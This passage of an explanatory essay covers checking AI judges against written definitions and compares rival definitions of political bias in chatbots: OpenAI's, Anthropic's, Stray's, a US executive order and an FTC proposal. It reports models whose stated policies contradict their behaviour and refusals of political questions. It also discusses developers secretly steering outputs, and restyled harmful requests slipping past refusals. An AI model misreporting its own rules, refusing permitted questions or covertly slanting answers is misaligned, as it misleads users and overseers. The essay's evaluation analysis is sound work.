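The study covers only two concepts, and its two expert evaluators were also co-authors, though they took no part in generating the specifications. It also did not test whether a judge labels texts better with a specification than with a paragraph of prose. A model's draft is therefore best used as a list of candidate features, which the person writing the definition can check against real cases and show to people exposed to the harm.

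### Asking a model for its own rule

If a judge may apply its own usage instead of the drafter's, the drafter could ask the judge what that usage is. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how well models' answers to such questions match their behaviour when users make harmful requests.

Mittal asked four models to state their policy for each of 45 categories of harm, including any exceptions, and sorted the answers into four types. Under an *absolute* rule, the model refuses every request. A *conditional* rule allows exceptions, such as requests for educational purposes. Under an *adaptive* rule, the response also depends on how the user frames the request, for instance as fiction. An *opaque* answer is too vague to test. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

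Mittal then sent the models requests from three benchmarks, without repeating their stated rules, and collected 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable cases in which a model's behavior matched its stated rule, averaged over the categories. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.25. But o4-mini's score excludes 13 categories in which it gave opaque answers. For hate speech, it replied only that it could not share its policy.

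In most violations, a model had claimed an absolute rule and then complied with a request that broke it. DeepSeek, for instance, said it always refused requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Few people would call that post harmful, so the stated rule may be at fault rather than the behaviour. The models were asked for precise, testable criteria, which may have pushed them towards stricter rules than they would otherwise have given.

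Some violations also seem to happen because the model fails to recognise a harmful request. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original wording but only 23% of the versions rewritten in other styles or languages. Another weakness is that DeepSeek both sorted the rules into types and was one of the four models tested, although GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its sorting decisions.

Although Mittal's study concerns how models answer users, not how they judge other models' replies, it gives a drafter good reason not to rely on a judge's description of its own standard. In Haslanger's terms, that description gives at most the manifest concept, and the judge's labels are better evidence of the operative one. A judge's explanations of individual verdicts can also be unreliable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include content that does not reflect the policy it was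 asked to apply.

### Three checks before using a judge

A drafter can adapt the experiments of Alloula and colleagues to a single category, using a few hundred replies that human raters have already labelled. The raters should also have recorded each reply's features, so that the drafter can work out the correct label after changing the definition.

The first check is to run the judge without the definition. If the labels hardly change, the definition may be redundant or the judge may be ignoring it, and the second check can show which. If they do change, the drafter should read the replies whose labels changed to see whether the definition made the labels better or worse.

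The second test is to run the judge with a definition altered so that some replies newly count and others no longer do. For the test only, a hate rule could add abuse of football fans and drop abuse based on religion. Both changes are needed because a judge that merely became stricter would pass a test that only added cases.

Suppose the new definition should change the labels of 100 replies out of 500. The judge changes 40 verdicts, but only 30 of them are among those 100. It has made 30% of the required changes and ten that the new definition does not require. Running the judge twice with the original instructions would show how many verdicts change by chance.

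The third step is to repeat the altered test with neutral labels, keeping the rest of the wording as close as possible. If the judge now gets 80 of the 100 changes right, the word "hateful" was probably interfering, and the drafter can keep the neutral labels or ask about each feature separately. Asking separately needs its own comparison with direct verdicts, as it does with human raters. If the judge still gets only 30 right, it may be unable to recognise the features, or the instructions may be unclear. Better examples, another judge, or a classifier trained on labels made under the taxonomy's own definition might help.

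## Political bias in chatbots: one category under rival definitions

Political bias is a good category for working through the whole procedure. Two AI companies, an academic researcher and the US government have defined it since the start of 2025, and they disagree about quite simple cases. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, concedes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

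### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI set out its definition in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It has five signs of bias, which the company calls axes:

- *user invalidation*: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- *user escalation*: echoing and amplifying the user's political stance;
- *personal political expression*: presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
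- *asymmetric coverage*: emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one;
- *political refusals*: declining a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI found these axes by reading its models' replies and looking for patterns, so they cover faults that those models had and that OpenAI regarded as bias. Factual error is not one of the axes, so a reply with false facts can get a perfect score. OpenAI points out that a reply can be biased even if all its facts are correct.

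The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics that OpenAI took from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one of an invasion. An AI judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply on every axis and gives it an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

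OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, mostly by giving opinions, covering one side or escalating. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones, but this comparison is fair only if the two sets of prompts are equally provocative, which is hard to establish.

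OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even these did not score zero. Readers need to know their score to judge the improvement. If GPT-4o's score of 0.107 fell by 30%, the new score would be about 0.075. If the reference answers score 0.05, the gap between the model's score and theirs would have shrunk by more than half, from 0.057 to 0.025, but if they score 0.01, it would have shrunk by only a third. The result is also somewhat circular, because GPT-5 thinking was both the judge and one of the models tested.

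### Less than 0.01% of what?

OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes, computer code and homework help, show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

The published figure, under 0.01% of all responses, has to be divided by the share of responses that are political to estimate how often ChatGPT is biased when the subject is politics. If all the biased responses are political, and political responses make up 1% of the total, fewer than 1% of political responses are biased. That limit rises to 10% if political responses make up 0.1% of the total, and to 50% if they make up 0.02%. The published figure does not show which limit applies. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

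### A cluster, a list or a sum

The five axes are hard to classify as one type of definition. Any one of them can make a reply biased, and none is necessary. When used to decide whether a reply has any bias at all, they form a threshold rule that one axis is enough to meet.

The overall score is more like a sum, because several faults should count for more than one fault. But under OpenAI's simplified instructions, the judge gives a final score that reflects all the axes, without set weights for combining them. A user who writes that the country is "being invaded" might get a reply that puts "invaded" in scare quotes, which is invalidation, or one that repeats the word and adds to the alarm, which is escalation. The judge has to decide which is worse.

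OpenAI's estimate for real traffic makes its definition of bias a cluster of features. Even the reference answers score above zero, so OpenAI must have used some cutoff to decide which responses show signs of bias. One serious fault or several slight ones might reach that cutoff, depending on weights that are only implicit in the judge's behaviour. OpenAI could make the definition easier to criticise by setting and publishing the weights itself.

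### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares two replies instead of grading one. An evaluator sends a chatbot two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories.

An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, applies three criteria. The main one, *even-handedness*, requires both replies to be helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* measures how often a reply acknowledges the other side, and *refusals* measures how often the chatbot declines.

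| | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%.

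Grok and Llama acknowledged the other side about equally often but were 30 points apart on even-handedness. These results are compatible because an essay for gun control that doesn't acknowledge the other side can still belong to an even-handed pair if the chatbot writes an equally good essay against gun control.

Even-handedness is a single criterion with several parts, and a practical version of the idea that bias is asymmetric treatment. It works well for questions of value but less well where one side has better evidence. Suppose most studies find that a policy did not reduce crime, and one user asks for research supporting the policy while another asks for research against it. An accurate chatbot will give the second user stronger evidence, and will score worse on even-handedness as a result.

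Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which ask for even-handed behaviour. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and Gemini still came first. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so the difference in setup may explain part of the five- or six-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.

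To check the judge, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same pairs. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Neither figure is corrected for chance. The six published scores average about 90%, and two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.56, a much weaker result than 92% suggests.

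The judges also applied different definitions of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The other judge did not count such pairs as even-handed.

### Letting each side decide

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure replies against their own idea of good behaviour. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would let the people on each side of a dispute decide whether a reply is neutral. His paper *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes *maximum equal approval*, which means that the same percentage of people on every side say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage is as high as possible.

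Stray first rejects two simpler criteria, accuracy and having no effect on people's views. People can deceive others using only true facts, and a model trained to have no effect on how people vote might achieve this by hiding good arguments from them. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several chatbots made people up to two percentage points more likely to favour Joe Biden, even though nobody had told the models to persuade. He does not count the shift as proof of bias, because it may have been legitimate if better arguments caused it, but not if the chatbots left out important information.

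Stray's criterion needs a survey. Suppose people on the left and right judge three answers to the same question:

| | Left approves | Right approves |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 85% | 40% |
| Answer 2 | 70% | 65% |
| Answer 3 | 60% | 60% |

Only answer 3 has equal approval, so only it meets the definition as worded. But Stray also describes the procedure as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. Answer 2 fits that description better, since at least 65% of each side accepts it. Answer 2 is the better choice because it satisfies more people on each side, so a drafter who adopts the criterion should allow a small gap in approval between the sides.

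The drafter must also decide which sides a debate has. Counting a small group that approves of nothing as a side would bring every answer's score close to zero, but excluding the group means ruling that its view may be left out. Surveys are also expensive. Testing one reply to each of OpenAI's 500 prompts with 100 people from each of two sides would take 100,000 judgments, so a model would probably have to predict what people would say.

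Stray's criterion has the advantage of containing no word like "legitimate" or "valid" for a company to interpret, so a company that disliked the result could not easily redefine the criterion. Stray presents it as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. That limit is sensible, because the approval of both sides is irrelevant to a factual question such as whether a particular state has abolished the death penalty.

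### The federal government as a customer

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", defines what federal agencies may buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its two principles for language models:

- *Truth-seeking*: models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
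- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

A model must satisfy both principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, so compliance is a single criterion with two parts. Truth-seeking covers the factual errors that OpenAI's axes leave out. Neutrality depends on the developer's intent, which raters cannot see in a reply. The clause about encoding judgments would prohibit a slant that the developer put there deliberately, but not an identical one that the model picked up by accident from its training text.

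The exception for visible judgments has a similar effect. According to a joint comment by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt. Two chatbots could then give the same partisan answer, but only the one with the secret prompt would break the rule.

The order also defines ideology partly by example. Its list of objectionable concepts, quoted in the same comment, includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, all ideas that the American right criticises. A contracting officer who generalised from these examples would look harder for left-leaning bias, though the order's general wording forbids partisan judgments of any kind.

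The White House budget office followed the order with guidance for agencies, and the Pentagon issued its own on 20 October 2026. The Pentagon memo, by the procurement official John Tenaglia, makes compliance mandatory and supplies templates for solicitations and contracts. Officials must get enough information from a vendor to determine whether a model complies. The memo also suggests that contracts define the key terms, and it lets each part of the department adapt the language to the context and risk of a purchase. Two offices could therefore buy the same chatbot under different definitions of an ideological judgment.

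### The FTC and Colorado

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed applying a similar idea to products that anyone can buy. In December 2025, another executive order directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides "state laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC (2026) responded in July with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" and asked for comments by the end of the month.

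The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the argument in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for accurate output that meets the user's objectives, and consumers reasonably believe this. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue a different objective therefore misleads them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model "to correct what the developer believes are ‘historical injustices’ in the facts". Hallucinations, errors caused by technical limits, are not deceptive in themselves. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

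The FTC adds that a company cannot excuse hidden steering by saying that a state law required it. Its main example is Colorado's 2024 AI act, which gave companies broad duties to prevent discriminatory outcomes, including some caused by their customers' foreseeable use of a system. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the act. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

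Colorado's narrowed AI law is mainly about disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The FTC still holds that the law "poses many of the same concerns", because developers might remain liable for discrimination by their customers and might quietly alter outputs to protect themselves. The agency argues that federal law overrides a state law where the two conflict.

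The two governments define "bias" differently, although their dispute is about more than the word. Suppose a developer changes the scores from its hiring screener after finding that the screener marks down women. The developer has removed a bias under a definition based on discrimination, but under the FTC's theory it may have introduced one if the new scores serve an aim that employers did not ask for and the developer did not mention. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could fall under the policy.

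### Objections to the FTC's definition

The three advocacy groups object that there is no unaltered model for developers to return to. After its first stage of training, a language model imitates patterns in text and is of little use for most tasks. Developers make it useful through further training, which always involves choices about what a good answer is. The groups accept that a medical classifier or a single chatbot statement can be accurate, but they deny that the idea of accuracy makes sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

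This objection is strong against any test of whether a chatbot is neutral overall, but weaker against a test of whether a company kept its promises. If a company advertises a chatbot as truth-seeking and secretly trains it to give false crime figures, one can call that deceptive without knowing what a perfectly neutral chatbot would be like. Sayyed (2026) supports this part of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, though he thinks other parts depart from the FTC's usual approach.

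The groups' other objections are harder to answer. The FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and the advertisements it quotes make different promises. xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC's examples of hidden aims, "historical injustices" and "so-called ‘equity’", come from one side of American politics. The groups call this viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment forbids, and warn that a later commission could use the same power against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccines. They object less to the July 2025 order, since a government may generally choose what it buys.

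Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists another FTC concern, that companies may change outputs under political or public pressure. Read literally, this could apply to a company that adjusted its public chatbot to win federal contracts without telling anyone.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and about twenty other attorneys general, including Colorado's, argue that correcting unlawful bias does not reduce accuracy. Sometimes it increases accuracy. They cite a genetic test that works less well for patients who are not white because most of its data came from white people, and better data would make it both fairer and more accurate. But their claim is too general, because an insurer's program may predict costs more accurately by using a characteristic that the law forbids it to use. Removing that characteristic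 would make the program less accurate, though legislators may well decide to accept that loss. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that reducing discrimination makes a system less accurate, and the same qualification applies.

The example in the FTC's proposal concerns distorted facts, so accurate information about a historical injustice such as slavery should be safe. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* overstates the proposal when it warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model gave such information. A developer might still avoid the subject, because the proposal leaves terms such as "ideological objectives" undefined. Arnold & Porter also finds it unclear whether a company could protect itself just by announcing that its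 outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

The proposal has limited legal force. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The attorneys general say that only Congress and the courts can decide whether federal law overrides state law. The FTC released a separate statement on disparate impact in August, but it appears not to have finalized the one on accuracy.

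### Three replies under every definition

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What should I know about the death penalty in the United States?" Here are three invented replies:

- The *one-sided* reply reports that courts have sentenced innocent people to death and that capital trials tend to cost more than others. Both points are accurate, but it gives none of the reasons people have for supporting the death penalty.
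- The *inaccurate* reply gives each side's best arguments at equal length, but adds that every state still has the death penalty. Many have abolished it.
- The *refusal* is one sentence: "I don't discuss political topics."

Anthropic's test needs two opposing requests, so for that row one has to imagine that a second user has asked from the other side.

| Definition | One-sided | Inaccurate | Refusal |
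|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biased: asymmetric coverage | Not biased: no axis covers errors | Biased, unless the Model Spec permits it |
| Anthropic | Biased only if the second user gets a better or worse reply | Not biased, if the second user gets an equally good reply | Counts against the chatbot as a refusal |
| Stray | Probably biased: few supporters would approve | Not biased, if both sides feel fairly included | Biased: a fuller answer would win more approval on both sides |
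| Executive order, truth-seeking | Unclear: the facts are true, but the order also asks for "objectivity" | Violation: a false answer to a factual question | Probably no violation: it contains nothing untrue |
| Executive order, neutrality | Violation only if the developer built in the slant and users cannot see it | No violation: the error serves no ideology | Probably no violation, if the chatbot refuses all sides |
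| FTC | Deceptive only if it serves a hidden aim | Not deceptive, if it is a hallucination | Deceptive only if it serves a hidden aim |

Each reply is biased under at least one definition but not under all of them. The inaccurate reply, and probably the refusal, would be classified differently under OpenAI's definition and the truth-seeking principle. If an evaluator logged 30 one-sided replies, 50 inaccurate ones and 20 refusals, they would count 50 cases of bias under OpenAI's definition: the one-sided replies and the refusals. Under the truth-seeking principle, if they read "objectivity" narrowly, they would also count 50, but these would be the inaccurate replies.

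OpenAI and Stray agree on all three replies but would disagree on a fourth. Suppose the chatbot sets out both sides fairly and ends with "Personally, I would abolish it." OpenAI counts that ending as personal political expression. Under Stray's criterion, the reply could still pass if enough supporters of the death penalty felt it represented them fairly and no other answer did better.

An evaluator can't apply the neutrality principle or the FTC's test to the log without knowing how the developer trained the chatbot. Those definitions suit an investigator who can demand documents. For a benchmark that includes only the replies, a drafter would do better to count one-sided coverage, factual errors and refusals separately. Whether a refusal also counts as "political bias" is a question for the people who will read the results, and the drafter can ask a sample of them from each political side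 to judge these same replies.
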